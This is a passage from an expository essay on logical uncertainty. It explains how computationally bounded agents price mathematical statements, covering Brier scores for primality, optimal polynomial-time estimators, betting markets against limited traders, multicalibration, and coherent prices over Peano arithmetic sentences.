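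MacFie assumes that the agent is betting "against nature", not against an opponent who could study her function and then choose the question, so he doesn't score the function by its worst case. An *input distribution* gives the probability that each question in the class comes up, and the quality of a function is its average Brier score under that distribution. For professional mathematics, MacFie has in mind a distribution that reflects the questions people meet in practice, but he leaves the theorist to specify it.

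### A random seven-digit number

Suppose every number from 1,000,000 to 9,999,999 is equally likely to come up. Of these 9,000,000 numbers, 586,081 are prime, or about 6.5 per cent. Someone who always says 0.065 gets a penalty of about 0.874 on each prime and 0.004 on each composite number, for an average of about 0.061.

Checking for divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 improves the score. Exactly 2,400,000 of the numbers are divisible by none of these, and 24.4 per cent of those are prime. The rule described above has no penalty on the other 6,600,000 numbers. On the 2,400,000 it has an average penalty of 0.244 × 0.756, or about 0.185, so its average over all the numbers is about 0.049.

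The same calculation works for any set of trial divisors. If the rule gives 0 to every number it finds to be composite and gives the rest a price p equal to the share of primes among them, its average score is 0.0651 × (1 − p).

| Rule | Price if no divisor turns up | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.250 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0.065 |
| Always 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.061 |
| Divide by 2, 3 and 5 | 0.244 | 0.049 |
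| Divide by 7, 11 and 13 as well | 0.34 | 0.043 |
| Divide by all 25 primes below 100 | 0.54 | 0.030 |
| Full test | 1 | 0 |

Primes are so rare that someone who always says 0 scores far better than someone who always says 1/2. Adjusting the price for the size of the number, from 0.072 at one million to 0.062 at ten million, would improve the Brier score of the constant price 0.065 by less than 0.00001, while the three easiest divisions improve it by about 0.012. For bets at random prices, a difference in profit is half the difference in Brier score, so the improvement from the divisions is worth a little over half a cent per one-dollar ticket.

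The intermediate scores in the table only make sense for someone without time to run the polynomial-time test for primes, which would score 0. Kosoy and Appel admit that, for this reason, their licence-plate example doesn't strictly fit their theory. They suggest replacing polynomial time with a tighter limit called NC, which covers problems that many processors can solve very quickly in parallel, but they don't develop that version.

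### The definition of an optimal estimator

Kosoy and Appel begin with a simple model in which the agent sees only a summary of each question. If the question is whether a seven-digit number is prime, the summary might be whether 2, 3 or 5 divides it. The agent must then give the same price to all numbers with the same summary, and the price with the lowest average squared error is the share of primes among them. This share is the ordinary conditional probability that a number is prime, given its summary. We can therefore describe conditional probability without using the concept, as the rule with the lowest average squared error among all rules that depend only on the summary.

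Their definition keeps this description but replaces "rules that depend only on the summary" with "efficient algorithms". Let T(x) be the truth value of question x, and let D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on be input distributions for questions of increasing size. For example, D_k could make all numbers with k digits equally likely. An algorithm P, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of k, is an *optimal polynomial-time estimator* if for every other such algorithm Q there is a negligible function ε with

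E[(P(k, x) − T(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(k, x) − T(x))²] + ε(k),

where E stands for the average over questions x drawn from D_k. In words, no efficient algorithm has an average Brier score that is better than P's by more than a negligible amount.

Complexity theorists had already used input distributions to study algorithms that give the exact answer to most questions. An optimal estimator need not be sure of the answer to any question. If an efficient algorithm is wrong with only negligible probability, treating its answers as prices of 0 and 1 gives an optimal estimator with a negligible average score. Kosoy and Appel call an estimator with a negligible average score *perfect*.

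**Negligible amounts.** A function ε is negligible if it eventually falls below 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and every other fixed power of 1/k, as 2⁻ᵏ does. The definition of optimality has to tolerate negligible differences in average score because usually no algorithm is exactly best. One can always store a few more answers in a program, and lucky guesses also help. Suppose the question is whether either factor of a product of two 50-digit primes ends in 7. A program could try a million random 50-digit numbers as divisors before falling back on the price suggested by the product's last digit. This would improve its average score by about 10⁻⁴⁴, and trying two million would improve it by twice as much. Without the tolerance, neither program could be optimal.

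**Random bits.** Kosoy and Appel let an algorithm toss coins, so E also averages over the tosses. Many efficient algorithms rely on random choices, and an estimator that is supposed to be the best available has to do at least as well as these. Replacing a random price by its average never worsens the expected squared error, but computing the average may take too long.

An **advice string** is extra information given to the algorithm that can depend on the size k but not on the particular question. One bit of advice for each k is enough to record whether the digit of π in place 10ᵏ is odd, but a short string can't record the answers for all the numbers with k digits. Advice can also replace coin tosses. For each k, at least one sequence of tosses gives a score no worse than the average over all sequences, and the advice can specify that sequence.

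Kosoy and Appel mostly use *logarithmic* advice, whose length is at most a constant times the logarithm of k, so squaring k only doubles the limit. They need advice to prove that estimators exist and to build rivals that use a specific number, such as a cut-off, for each size. They admit that algorithms with advice aren't entirely realistic. One can think of them as devices that answer quickly after a slow period of preparation, provided that some algorithm can compute the advice. *New paper*, a December 2016 announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which partly funded the work, describes them roughly as programs with infinitely long source code. More advice makes it easier to find a good estimator but harder for that estimator to be optimal, because its rivals can use more advice too.

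### A case where one half is the best price

An estimator is optimal if no efficient algorithm does better, but this is usually too hard to prove. Kosoy and Appel give an example that relies on the assumption from cryptography that one-way functions exist. A *one-way function* f is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a common candidate. Much of cryptography depends on one-way functions, although nobody has proved that they exist.

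A *hard-core predicate* of f is a yes-or-no property of x that is easy to compute from x, but that no efficient algorithm given only f(x) can guess with a probability of success more than negligibly above 1/2. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin found a way to get such a property from any one-way function. For random k-bit strings x and y, the property is whether the number of places where both strings have a 1 is odd, and the algorithm sees only f(x) and y. If x = 1011 and y = 0110, there is one such place, so the answer is yes.

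Kosoy and Appel also require that f never give the same output for two different inputs. The published strings then determine x, and therefore the answer, just as a number's digits determine whether it is prime.

They prove that the constant 1/2 is an optimal estimator for this problem. Suppose an efficient algorithm Q had an average Brier score of 0.24, however large k became. We could guess each answer by saying "yes" with a probability equal to Q's price. The chance of a wrong guess is then the distance between the price and the truth value. The average distance is at most the square root of the average squared distance, √0.24, or about 0.49. The guesses would therefore be right at least 51 per cent of the time, which no efficient algorithm can achieve for a hard-core predicate however large k becomes. In general, if Q's score is δ below 1/4, the guesses are right with a probability of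 at least 1/2 + δ, so δ must be negligible.

This is a much better reason to say 1/2 than the worst-case one, because no efficient rule does noticeably better on average. In the worst case, 1/2 beat even rules that were right about most of the questions. People who assign probability 0.5 to a remote digit of π presumably believe that something similar holds for π, but they have no proof.

### An estimator for every problem

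With logarithmic advice, every problem, even an undecidable one, has a certain kind of optimal estimator. Kosoy and Appel prove this with two separate parameters, the question size n and a time budget of t steps. For each n and t, the advice is the short program with the lowest average Brier score on questions of size n when run for t steps. The estimator runs that program.

Kosoy and Appel call this construction "rather trivial", and the hard part is proving it optimal. When the budget is t, a rival's running time can be any fixed power of t, such as t² steps. The estimator does at least as well as this rival if given a budget of t², but may do worse with a budget of t. So the proof has to show that raising the budget from t to t² usually makes little difference.

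The budgets here are 10, 100, 10,000, 10⁸ and so on, each the square of the one before. A program that always prints 1/2 is short, so once the limits allow that program, the estimator's average score is at most 0.25. After that the score never rises, and it can't fall below 0. The later improvements therefore total at most 0.25, so no more than 24 of them can be larger than 0.01. The estimator can do much worse than its rival at only a few budgets.

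To make this precise, Kosoy and Appel replace the negligible functions with a larger class. They allow a shortfall ε(n, t) if there are a constant M and a polynomial p such that, for every n,

Σ ε(n, t)/(t log t) ≤ M · log log p(n),

where the sum runs over all budgets t from 2 upwards. The sum of 1/(t log t) by itself grows without limit, though extremely slowly, so ε can't stay above any fixed positive number as t grows. But it can be large at occasional budgets.

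The larger class makes the theorem weaker. Running times only slightly longer than polynomial, such as n^(log n) steps, are called *quasi-polynomial*. Kosoy and Appel show that any problem a quasi-polynomial algorithm can solve counts as completely certain by this standard. The estimators can therefore represent uncertainty only about harder problems. Factoring may be one of them, since the fastest known methods take much longer than quasi-polynomial time.

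The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the advice. For a hard problem, finding the best short program could take an enormous amount of computation, and for some problems no algorithm can find it.

### Learning from solved examples

For some problems the estimator can find a good program by itself. Kosoy and Appel call a problem *samplable* if an efficient algorithm can generate random questions together with their answers, with the questions coming up in approximately the right proportions. They compare this to an exam in which the examiner knows the answers but the students can't easily find them. For example, someone who picks two large primes and multiplies them knows whether either prime ends in 7, which is hard to find out from the product.

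Their estimator for a samplable problem works in four steps:

1. It generates a batch of solved examples.
2. It runs every program up to a certain length on all of them, stopping each run after t steps.
3. It picks the program with the lowest average squared error on the examples.
4. It runs that program on the actual question and reports the result as its price.

The maximum program length, L, is about log₂ t bits, so there are only about 2t programs to try and the whole search takes polynomial time. The method resembles Levin's universal search, which solves a problem almost as fast as the best program does by trying all programs. It is also a standard form of machine learning, which chooses the hypothesis (here, a program) with the smallest error on the training data.

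A program might look good on the examples by luck. With 2L² examples, the chance that a given program's average on them is off by more than 1/√L is at most about e⁻ᴸ. There are fewer than 2ᴸ⁺¹ programs, and 2 is less than e, so the chance that any of them is off by that much shrinks to zero as L grows.

The sampler's answers can be noisy, as long as their errors average to zero for each question. If t′ is such an answer to question x and p is a program's price, the average of (p − t′)² is (p − T(x))² plus the variance of the noise. The noise adds the same amount to every program's expected score, so it doesn't change their ranking.

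This estimator needs only as much advice as the sampler does. It is still optimal, in the weaker sense of the previous theorem, against estimators that have logarithmic advice. Kosoy and Appel consider this one of the paper's central results.

The method is impractical. With a time budget of a million steps per run, the estimator generates 722 examples and tries all 1,048,575 programs of up to 19 bits. At a billion steps per second, the search would take almost nine days, although the estimator could reuse the result for other questions of the same size. In ordinary text, 19 bits is a little over two characters, which is unlikely to be enough even for a program that divides by 2, 3 and 5.

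The guarantee is also too weak to be useful at this scale. The proof shows that the chosen program's average score is probably within 2/√L of the best available. For L = 19 that margin is 0.46, which is larger than the 0.25 scored by a constant price of 1/2. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would require L = 40,000, and therefore about 2⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps. More examples would tighten the guarantee, but every extra bit of program length would still double the number of programs to try.

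Many mathematical questions also lack a sampler, a procedure that generates typical questions together with their answers. A teacher can multiply primes to produce any number of solved factoring exercises, but nobody knows how to generate typical open conjectures with their answers.

### Problems with no optimal estimator

Without advice, some problems have no optimal estimator. The class that asks only about the digits of π in places 10ᵏ was one example, if no efficient algorithm can find those digits. MIRI explains that such problems may have several estimators, like the two constant programs in that example, where none is better than the others and no single estimator can match them all.

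Kosoy and Appel show in general that if an estimator uses no advice and is optimal among algorithms without advice, it is also optimal among algorithms with a fixed number of advice bits. An algorithm with one advice bit, for example, switches between two programs without advice according to the size of the question. The estimator scores at most negligibly worse than either program, so it also scores at most negligibly worse than any algorithm that switches between them.

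Now suppose all questions of the same size have the same answer. An estimator given that answer as one bit of advice makes no errors, so an optimal estimator must also be perfect. If no efficient algorithm without advice is perfect, then no optimal estimator without advice exists.

The same difficulty probably affects much more natural problems. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a proof that is easy to check. Kosoy and Appel construct a problem into which every NP problem with an efficiently generated input distribution can be translated. The general theorem gives this problem an optimal estimator that uses logarithmic advice. No optimal estimator exists without advice unless randomized quasi-polynomial algorithms can solve every NP problem that has only one question of each size, which Kosoy and Appel think unlikely. They leave open whether a fixed number of advice bits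 would be enough.

In 2016, MIRI said that practical optimal estimators without advice were known to exist only in some very special cases. The conditions under which they exist in general were an open problem.

### How far two optimal estimators can differ

If a problem does have an optimal estimator, it has many, because one can change the price of any single question without affecting the asymptotic comparison. But any two of them are close on average. Suppose that P and Q are both optimal, and consider a third algorithm that runs both and reports the midpoint of their prices. On every question, the midpoint's squared error is the average of the two squared errors minus a quarter of the squared difference between the prices:

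((P + Q)/2 − T)² = ½(P − T)² + ½(Q − T)² − ¼(P − Q)².

For example, if the statement is true, prices of 0.2 and 0.6 have penalties of 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40, while their midpoint, 0.4, has a penalty of 0.36. If the statement is false, the average is 0.20 and the midpoint's penalty is 0.16. The midpoint's penalty is 0.04 lower in both cases. Averaging P and Q is also an efficient algorithm, so its average penalty can't be more than negligibly lower than that of an optimal estimator. The average of (P − Q)² must therefore be negligible.

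Kosoy and Appel prove this uniqueness theorem by a different method, for a closely related kind of estimator that they define by its resistance to an efficient opponent. The theorem gives some support to the idea of a correct price, because two people who agree on the class of questions, the input distribution and the limits on computation will assign nearly the same prices to most questions if both use optimal rules.

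However, optimal estimators agree only on average, and only for large k. Two optimal estimators for the numbers with k digits may disagree completely about every number with fewer than a million digits. Even for large k, they may disagree about questions that hardly ever come up. An optimal estimator can also give a price of exactly 1 to a false statement, if this happens rarely enough. Kosoy and Appel mention that a logarithmic penalty might prevent such mistakes, but say that it creates other difficulties.

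### When the distribution changes

Average scores depend on the input distribution, which often nobody knows exactly. For example, your friend might point out only licence plates that look prime. Kosoy and Appel reply that an optimal estimator remains optimal under many other distributions.

The table of seven-digit numbers shows why. If only numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 came up, about 16 per cent of them would be prime, so 0.065 would no longer be the best constant price. The rule that divides by 2, 3 and 5 would need no adjustment, because it already gives 0 to the multiples of 3, and about 24.4 per cent of the rest would still be prime.

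The general theorem allows any efficient algorithm to assign a weight to each question, as long as the weights have an upper limit. If enough advice is available, an estimator that is optimal for the original distribution is also optimal for the reweighted one. To see why, suppose a rival did noticeably better on the questions with large weights. A hybrid could then use the rival's price whenever the weight was above some cut-off and the estimator's price otherwise. For a suitable cut-off, the hybrid would beat the estimator under the original distribution, contradicting its optimality. The advice records the cut-off for each size.

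Reweighting the questions increases the permitted shortfall, because Kosoy and Appel divide it by the average weight. If the weights are 1 for the questions that remain and 0 for the others, the average weight is the share that remains. Keeping two numbers in five makes the permitted shortfall 2.5 times as large, which hardly matters if it was negligible to begin with. Keeping only one of the k-digit numbers multiplies it by 9 × 10ᵏ⁻¹, and then the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem also doesn't cover questions that never came up under the original distribution.

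An efficient algorithm must also be able to compute the weights. Suppose your friend secretly leaves out all multiples of 7. The share of primes among the numbers that pass your three tests then rises from 24.4 to about 28.5 per cent, and your rule is no longer the best available. You could correct the price if you knew what your friend was doing, but you could never tell from the three divisions alone which numbers were missing.

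## Betting against opponents with limited computing power

De Finetti's theorem assumes an opponent who can find any Dutch book, including one that depends on knowing the sixth decimal of π. A gambler with no more computing power than the person who set the prices may be unable to find the winning stakes, so incoherent prices can be safe in practice. This suggests requiring only that no opponent with a given amount of computing power can profit from the prices, which is a weaker condition than coherence.

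### A market with two dates

MacFie expresses this demand in the language of finance. On the first date, a seller posts a price f(x) for every string x. A *trader*, which is an algorithm that looks at the prices and decides what to buy and sell, then chooses a holding g(x) of tickets on each x. A negative holding means that it sells tickets. On the second date, each ticket on x pays F(x). The trader's gain on x is F(x)g(x) − f(x)g(x), and its total gain on strings of length n is

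bₙ(g) = Σ (F(x) − f(x)) · g(x),

where the sum runs over all strings of n bits.

For a yes-or-no question, F(x) is the truth value, and somebody must compute it by the second date. F(x) can also be the expected value of a random quantity, such as the payout of a complicated financial contract under an agreed model. In that case, nobody has to compute F exactly if people can simulate the quantity. No news arrives between the two dates, so a trader can beat the seller only by calculating better or by luck. MacFie admits that in a more realistic market, people would also have to choose between calculating for longer and waiting for more information.

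The traders belong to a fixed class, such as all polynomial-time algorithms. MacFie also suggests limiting the size of their holdings and the number of different tickets they hold, because nobody could trade in all 2ⁿ strings of length n. Prices allow *strict* arbitrage if some trader in the class gains at infinitely many lengths and loses at none. They allow *relaxed* arbitrage if some trader in the class gains more than a negligible amount at infinitely many lengths and loses more than a negligible amount at only finitely many.

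MacFie's paper gives the condition for "negligible" as n^(−o(1)), apparently by mistake. That would make a constant gain of 1/2 negligible but not a gain of 2⁻ⁿ. The standard condition, used below and in the definition of an optimal estimator, is n^(−ω(1)).

The rule that prices "n is prime" at 1/ln n allows both kinds of arbitrage. At each length from three bits up, a trader can sell one ticket on the power of 2, which is written in binary as 1 followed by zeros. That number is never prime, so the trader keeps the whole price. At 20 bits, the trader sells a ticket on 524,288 for about 7.6 cents. The gain shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the length, so it is not negligible. Whoever sets the prices could price these numbers at 0, but the trader could then sell tickets on multiples of 3 or 5.

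### From profit to accuracy

There are more than half a million 20-bit numbers, so correcting the price of one of them would barely change the average Brier score. To connect profit with accuracy, we have to average the trader's gain over the same input distribution as the score. Let T be the truth value, f the price and g the trader's stake, which must lie between −1 and 1. The average gain per question is

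γ = E[(T − f) · g].

If γ is positive, the trader tends to buy tickets that are too cheap and sell tickets that are too expensive. The seller can therefore improve her prices by moving each of them in the direction of the trader's bet, from f to f + γg. The new squared error is

(T − f − γg)² = (T − f)² − 2γ(T − f)g + γ²g².

On average, the middle term lowers the score by 2γ². The last term raises it by at most γ², because g² is never more than 1. The average Brier score therefore falls by at least γ². If a trader gains 0.05 per question, copying its bets lowers the average score by at least 0.0025. If a new price is below 0 or above 1, the seller can replace it with 0 or 1 respectively, which brings it closer to the true value.

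Kosoy and Appel prove two theorems that make this connection precise for efficient algorithms. They call an estimator inexploitable if no efficient opponent who sees the question and the price can choose bounded stakes that gain more than a negligible amount on average.

One theorem is that every inexploitable estimator is optimal, meaning that no efficient rival scores noticeably better on average. Suppose that P is the estimator and Q is a rival. A trader can use Q − P as its stake, buying where Q is higher and selling where Q is lower. On every question,

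(P − T)² = (Q − T)² − (Q − P)² + 2(Q − P)(T − P).

The last term is twice the trader's gain. If that gain averages at most 0.01, P's average score is at most 0.02 worse than Q's. This direction loses only a factor of two and requires no advice.

The theorem in the other direction gives a weaker bound. By the calculation above, if no rival's score is more than δ better than the estimator's, no trader can gain more than √δ. For example, an estimator whose score is within 0.0001 of the best could still lose a cent per question to a trader. This makes no difference under the standard definition of "negligible", because the square root of a negligible function is also negligible. But if the shortfall only has to shrink like 1/t, where t measures the available resources, the theorem guarantees only that the trader's gain shrinks like 1/√t.

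The second theorem also needs a little advice. Kosoy and Appel's proof turns a successful trader into a better estimator, which needs advice on roughly how far to move the prices and whether to follow the trader or bet against it. For each size of question, the advice gives the distance as a power of 1/2 and the direction as a sign, and logarithmic length is always enough. A step of 1/1024, for example, requires only the number 10 and the sign.

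### Correcting the prices

The seller can repeat the correction until no trader in the class gains more than ε on average. She starts with a price of 1/2 for every question. At each step, she finds a trader that gains more than ε on average and moves her prices by γ times that trader's stakes.

The process ends after at most 1/(4ε²) rounds, because the average Brier score starts at 1/4, falls by more than ε² in each round, and can't go below 0. This bound doesn't depend on the number of traders or the difficulty of the questions. It is 100 rounds for ε = 0.05 and 2,500 for ε = 0.01.

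Suppose the questions are whether random seven-digit numbers are prime, and the class contains four traders. One buys a ticket on every number and another sells one on every number. The third, which we can call the divider, sells a ticket if 2, 3 or 5 divides the number and buys one otherwise. The fourth does the opposite. With ε = 0.02, the seller might go through these steps:

| Round | Trader whose bets she copies | Its average gain | Price if 2, 3 or 5 divides | Price otherwise | Average Brier score |
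|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2500 |
| 1 | Sells every ticket | 0.435 | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.0609 |
| 2 | Divider | 0.096 | 0 | 0.161 | 0.0511 |
| 3 | Divider | 0.022 | 0 | 0.183 | 0.0502 |

After three rounds no trader gains more than 0.017, so she stops, well short of the limit of 625 rounds. The best prices based on these divisions are 0 and 0.244, with a score of 0.0492. She gets close to these prices without counting the primes in each group, although she has to know how much the traders gain.

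Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2009), in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, use essentially this argument to prove a general theorem in complexity theory. For any function with values between 0 and 1, however hard to compute, and any class of test functions, there is a second function that no test in the class distinguishes from the first by more than ε. The second function can be computed by combining on the order of 1/ε² of the tests. In betting terms, the first function gives the truth values, the tests are the traders' stakes, and the second function gives the prices. Trevisan and colleagues move the function by a fixed ε in each round and keep a running total, which they restrict to the range from 0 to 1 only when they read the result. This makes each price a single weighted sum of the traders' stakes, but the proof is slightly longer.

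The resulting prices may be a poor guide to individual answers. For example, if the questions are too hard for every trader in the class, the seller may price every question at 1/2. This price is too high for some questions and too low for others, but no trader can tell which are which well enough to gain more than ε.

Finding the prices is also much harder than using them. To measure a trader's gain, the seller needs the answers to typical questions. For a samplable problem, she can estimate the gain from solved examples. Otherwise the theorem shows only that suitable prices exist and that a fairly small program could compute them.

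### A seller with more computing power than the traders

To price one question, the seller may have to work out the stakes of every trader whose bets she has copied. With ε = 0.01 that could be 2,500 traders, so she needs far more computing power than any one of them. Trevisan and colleagues show that in general she must have more computing power than the traders. They measure computing power by the size of a *circuit*, a fixed network of simple logical operations. For each size s, they find a class of questions whose answers no circuit of size s can predict much better than chance, but which a somewhat larger circuit can compute exactly. Against a seller limited to size s, a trader with the larger circuit can gain at least 45 cents per question on average, almost as much as the 50 cents the trader would gain against a constant price of 1/2.

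In this example, the questions depend on s. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) avoids this difficulty by fixing the questions first and then choosing s. It shows that for any set of truth values on strings of n bits, there is a size s for which some seller's circuit of size s can limit even traders of size s¹⁰⁰ to an average gain of 0.1. The choice of s depends on the truth values, but s is always below a bound that does not depend on them.

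We can see why by letting larger and larger traders into the market. Whenever a new trader gains more than 0.1, correcting the prices lowers the average score by more than 0.01. A score that starts at 0.25 can fall by that much at most 25 times. So if we allow each trader to be vastly larger than the seller's current circuit, we must soon reach a stage where none of them gains more than 0.1. Kosoy and Appel's existence theorem relies on similar reasoning about time budgets. However, Dwork and Tankala's upper limit for s in this case is enormous, at n to the power 10³⁰⁰.

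They develop the result further in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025, revised April 2026). They note that the result was already implicit in a 2021 theorem about algorithmic fairness, but that nobody had explored the theorem's consequences for complexity theory.

### Tests instead of traders

Research on fairness led to the same mathematics through the question of when predictions about people are good enough. Suppose we write the true answer beside each question on a long list. On a second copy of the list, we instead write "yes" with probability equal to the question's price, and "no" otherwise. A test takes a question and its answer and either accepts or rejects the pair. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) calls a prediction rule good if no test in a given class accepts pairs from the two lists at noticeably different rates.

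Every test corresponds to a trader. Let A(x, 1) be 1 if the test accepts question x with the answer "yes" and 0 if it rejects that pair, and define A(x, 0) in the same way for "no". The difference between the acceptance rates on the two lists is

E[(T − f) · (A(x, 1) − A(x, 0))],

which is the average gain of a trader whose stake is A(x, 1) − A(x, 0). For example, a test that accepts only even numbers marked "prime" corresponds to a trader that buys a ticket on every even number. If its gain is strongly negative, the random list contains too many even "primes". A list drawn from prices that no trader can exploit would pass for the real one with every test in the corresponding class, even though many of its answers could be wrong.

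The strength of this guarantee depends on whether the traders see the prices. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) distinguishes two standards. *Multiaccuracy* requires that no trader in the class gains much from stakes that depend only on the question. *Multicalibration* requires this even if we count only questions with prices in a particular band, such as 0.1 to 0.2. A trader that sees the prices can bet only on questions in such a band. In the table above, it could tell from a price of 0.183 that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide the number, without doing any division.

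The difference is small for Kosoy and Appel, because an efficient trader can usually compute an efficient seller's price. It matters more in Trevisan and colleagues' theorem, where computing the price can take far more work than a trader can do. The correction method still works if the seller corrects only the prices in the band where a trader gains. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) describes a version that measures the gain on a sample of questions with known outcomes. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) gives a stronger version of the theorem, which sorts the questions into groups and sets each price to the true share of "yes" answers in its group. Questions with several possible answers, such as which digit is in a given place of π, are harder. The survey *Calibration through the Lens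 of Indistinguishability* (2025) lists finding efficient and meaningful standards for such questions as an open problem.

### Prices for satisfiable formulas

So far the questions have come from a fixed distribution. In MacFie's market, traders can also choose which tickets to trade, and he gives a limit on what a seller can achieve in that case. Suppose each question is whether a logical formula is satisfiable, and both the seller and the traders are limited to polynomial time. Then, unless P = NP, for any prices there is a trader who gains more than a fixed amount K at infinitely many lengths.

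MacFie takes this from *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case* (Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma, 2007), which is about algorithms that answer yes or no. The paper's main lemma concerns any efficient algorithm that fails to solve satisfiability. Given a description of the algorithm, one can efficiently produce, for infinitely many n, at most three formulas, at least one of which the algorithm gets wrong.

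The proof begins by using the algorithm, B, to search for a satisfying assignment. If B answers "yes" for a formula, we set the formula's first variable to true and then to false, which gives two shorter formulas, and run B on both. If B answers "yes" for either of them, we continue with that one. If it answers "no" for both, at least one of its three answers is wrong, because a formula is satisfiable exactly when at least one of the two shorter ones is.

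The next step is to find a formula on which this search fails. Consider the statement "some satisfiable formula of length n makes the search fail". Anyone can check it quickly if given the formula and an assignment that satisfies it, so it is an NP statement and we can translate it into a formula φ. For infinitely many n the statement is true, and therefore φ is satisfiable. We run the search on φ, with three possible results:

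1. B answers "no" for φ, which is a mistake.
2. The search runs into a contradiction, which gives us three formulas.
3. The search succeeds and gives us a satisfiable formula x on which it fails. We then run it on x, and either B wrongly answers "no" or we get a contradiction.

To apply the lemma to prices, we treat a price of at least 1/2 as a "yes" and any lower price as a "no". If an answer is wrong, a trader who bets one ticket against it gains at least 50 cents. For instance, if the seller prices an unsatisfiable formula at 0.6, the trader sells a ticket for 60 cents and pays nothing out. The lemma doesn't identify the wrong answer, but the list has only three positions, so the answer in at least one of them must be wrong infinitely often. A trader who always bets against the answer in that position gains at least 50 cents infinitely often, which confirms MacFie's claim for any K below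 1/2.

This isn't enough for arbitrage under either of MacFie's definitions, because the same trader may lose up to 50 cents at other lengths. Betting on all three formulas doesn't remove the risk. Suppose the ticket on a formula costs 0.6 and the tickets on the two shorter ones cost 0.4 each. Rounding these prices gives contradictory answers, but the prices are coherent, since there could be a 0.2 chance that both shorter formulas are satisfiable. A trader who sells the ticket on the longer formula and buys the other two spends 20 cents, and loses all of it if none of the formulas is satisfiable. MacFie says it isn't clear from current complexity theory whether a seller can avoid his kind of arbitrage.

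Gutfreund and colleagues also show that, unless P = NP, every polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability has an efficient source of random formulas on which it is wrong more than one time in six, at infinitely many lengths. In *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper*, Vereshchagin raises the rate for randomized algorithms to just under one in three, assuming that such algorithms can't solve every NP problem. Even at an error rate of one in three, a trader that always bets against the rounded price isn't guaranteed to profit, because it can lose as much on each correct answer as it earns on a mistake.

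A trader who can choose the questions is much stronger. If the seller prices every formula at 1/2, a trader can sell a ticket on "p and not p", padded to any length, and gain 50 cents each time. When formulas come up at random, a particular string of n bits might appear only once in 2ⁿ draws, so this trader would gain almost nothing on average. Kosoy and Appel's guarantee for reweighted questions doesn't help the seller here, because it is useless when nearly all the weight goes to one string.

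In Gutfreund and colleagues' result, the source of formulas may also depend on the algorithm being tested, so the result doesn't cover a seller who knows the source in advance and adapts her prices to it. For all anyone knows, P and NP could differ even though, for every efficient source fixed in advance, a seller could find prices that are almost always right. Gutfreund and colleagues do find a single source on which every efficient algorithm errs, assuming that efficient randomized algorithms can't solve every NP problem. But generating its formulas takes slightly more than polynomial time, and the guaranteed error rate may shrink towards zero, though as slowly as one likes.

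## The view that every sentence should have a market price

The traders so far have dealt in one class of questions at a time, such as "is n prime?". Many mathematical beliefs do not belong to such a class. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, and nobody knows of a calculation that would settle it. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) recall being tempted to raise their confidence in the conjecture when Yitang Zhang proved a weaker result about primes within a fixed distance of each other. They ask how much they should have raised it.

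Statements also bear on one another across subjects. In the comments on *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016), a blog post for mathematicians, Corfield quotes the topologist John Morgan on the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about three-dimensional spaces. Morgan says experts had no consensus on it until William Thurston made it part of a much broader conjecture. Evidence for the broader conjecture, none of it about Poincaré's, then convinced them of both. A plausibility function for a single class can't represent this connection, because the broader conjecture isn't in the class.

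The obvious remedy is to price every sentence of a language that can express all these claims. The standard example is the language of Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for whole numbers with addition and multiplication. It can express Goldbach's conjecture, the twin prime conjecture and any claim about what a given program will output. Combining its sentences with "and", "or" and "not" gives more sentences of the same language, so we can compare the price of a combination with the prices of its parts.

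### Probabilities over complete theories

In 1964 Gaifman worked out what coherent prices for such a language would be. PA leaves some sentences open. A *complete theory* adds an answer to every one of them without contradicting itself, and we can treat each complete theory as a possible state of the world. If we spread probability over these theories, the price of a sentence is the total probability of the theories that contain it. Such prices satisfy three conditions:

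- Every provable sentence has price 1.
- Every refutable sentence has price 0.
- The price of A is the price of "A and B" plus the price of "A and not B".

Conversely, any prices that satisfy these conditions come from some distribution over complete theories, a theorem that Yuan credits to Gaifman. MacFie decided against this approach and started from deductive uncertainty itself.

The approach can account for doubt about sentences that PA can't settle, but not for doubt about a digit of π, because every complete theory contains the right answer. Another problem is that no algorithm can compute the prices.

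To see why, suppose that an algorithm P computes a coherent price for every sentence and gives 1 to every theorem of PA. The prices of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, so P gives 0 to every refutable sentence. Now write a program D that works as follows. (A standard trick lets a program refer to its own code.)

1. D forms the sentence "D outputs 0".
2. It runs P to find the price of that sentence.
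3. It outputs 1 if the price is above 1/2, and 0 otherwise.

D always stops, because P does. If P's price for "D outputs 0" is above 1/2, D outputs 1. PA can prove this by following the computation step by step, so it refutes "D outputs 0", and the price should have been 0. If the price is 1/2 or less, D outputs 0, PA proves the sentence, and the price should have been 1. P is wrong in both cases, so no such algorithm exists, assuming PA is consistent.

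The proof hardly uses coherence. It shows that no algorithm can price all provable sentences above 1/2 and all refutable ones below 1/2. Any algorithm that gives each sentence one final price therefore badly misprices some decidable sentences, even by this weak standard.

One solution is to let prices change over time and require coherence only of the values they settle on. A crude procedure could start every sentence at 0, search through all possible proofs, and raise a sentence to 1 when it finds a proof of it. Every theorem would end at 1 and every refutable sentence at 0. But until the procedure found a proof of the value of a particular digit of π, it would price all ten possible values at 0. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Demski with a 2012 procedure whose prices are fully coherent in the limit. The harder problem was to set good prices before finding the proofs.

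### The Benford test

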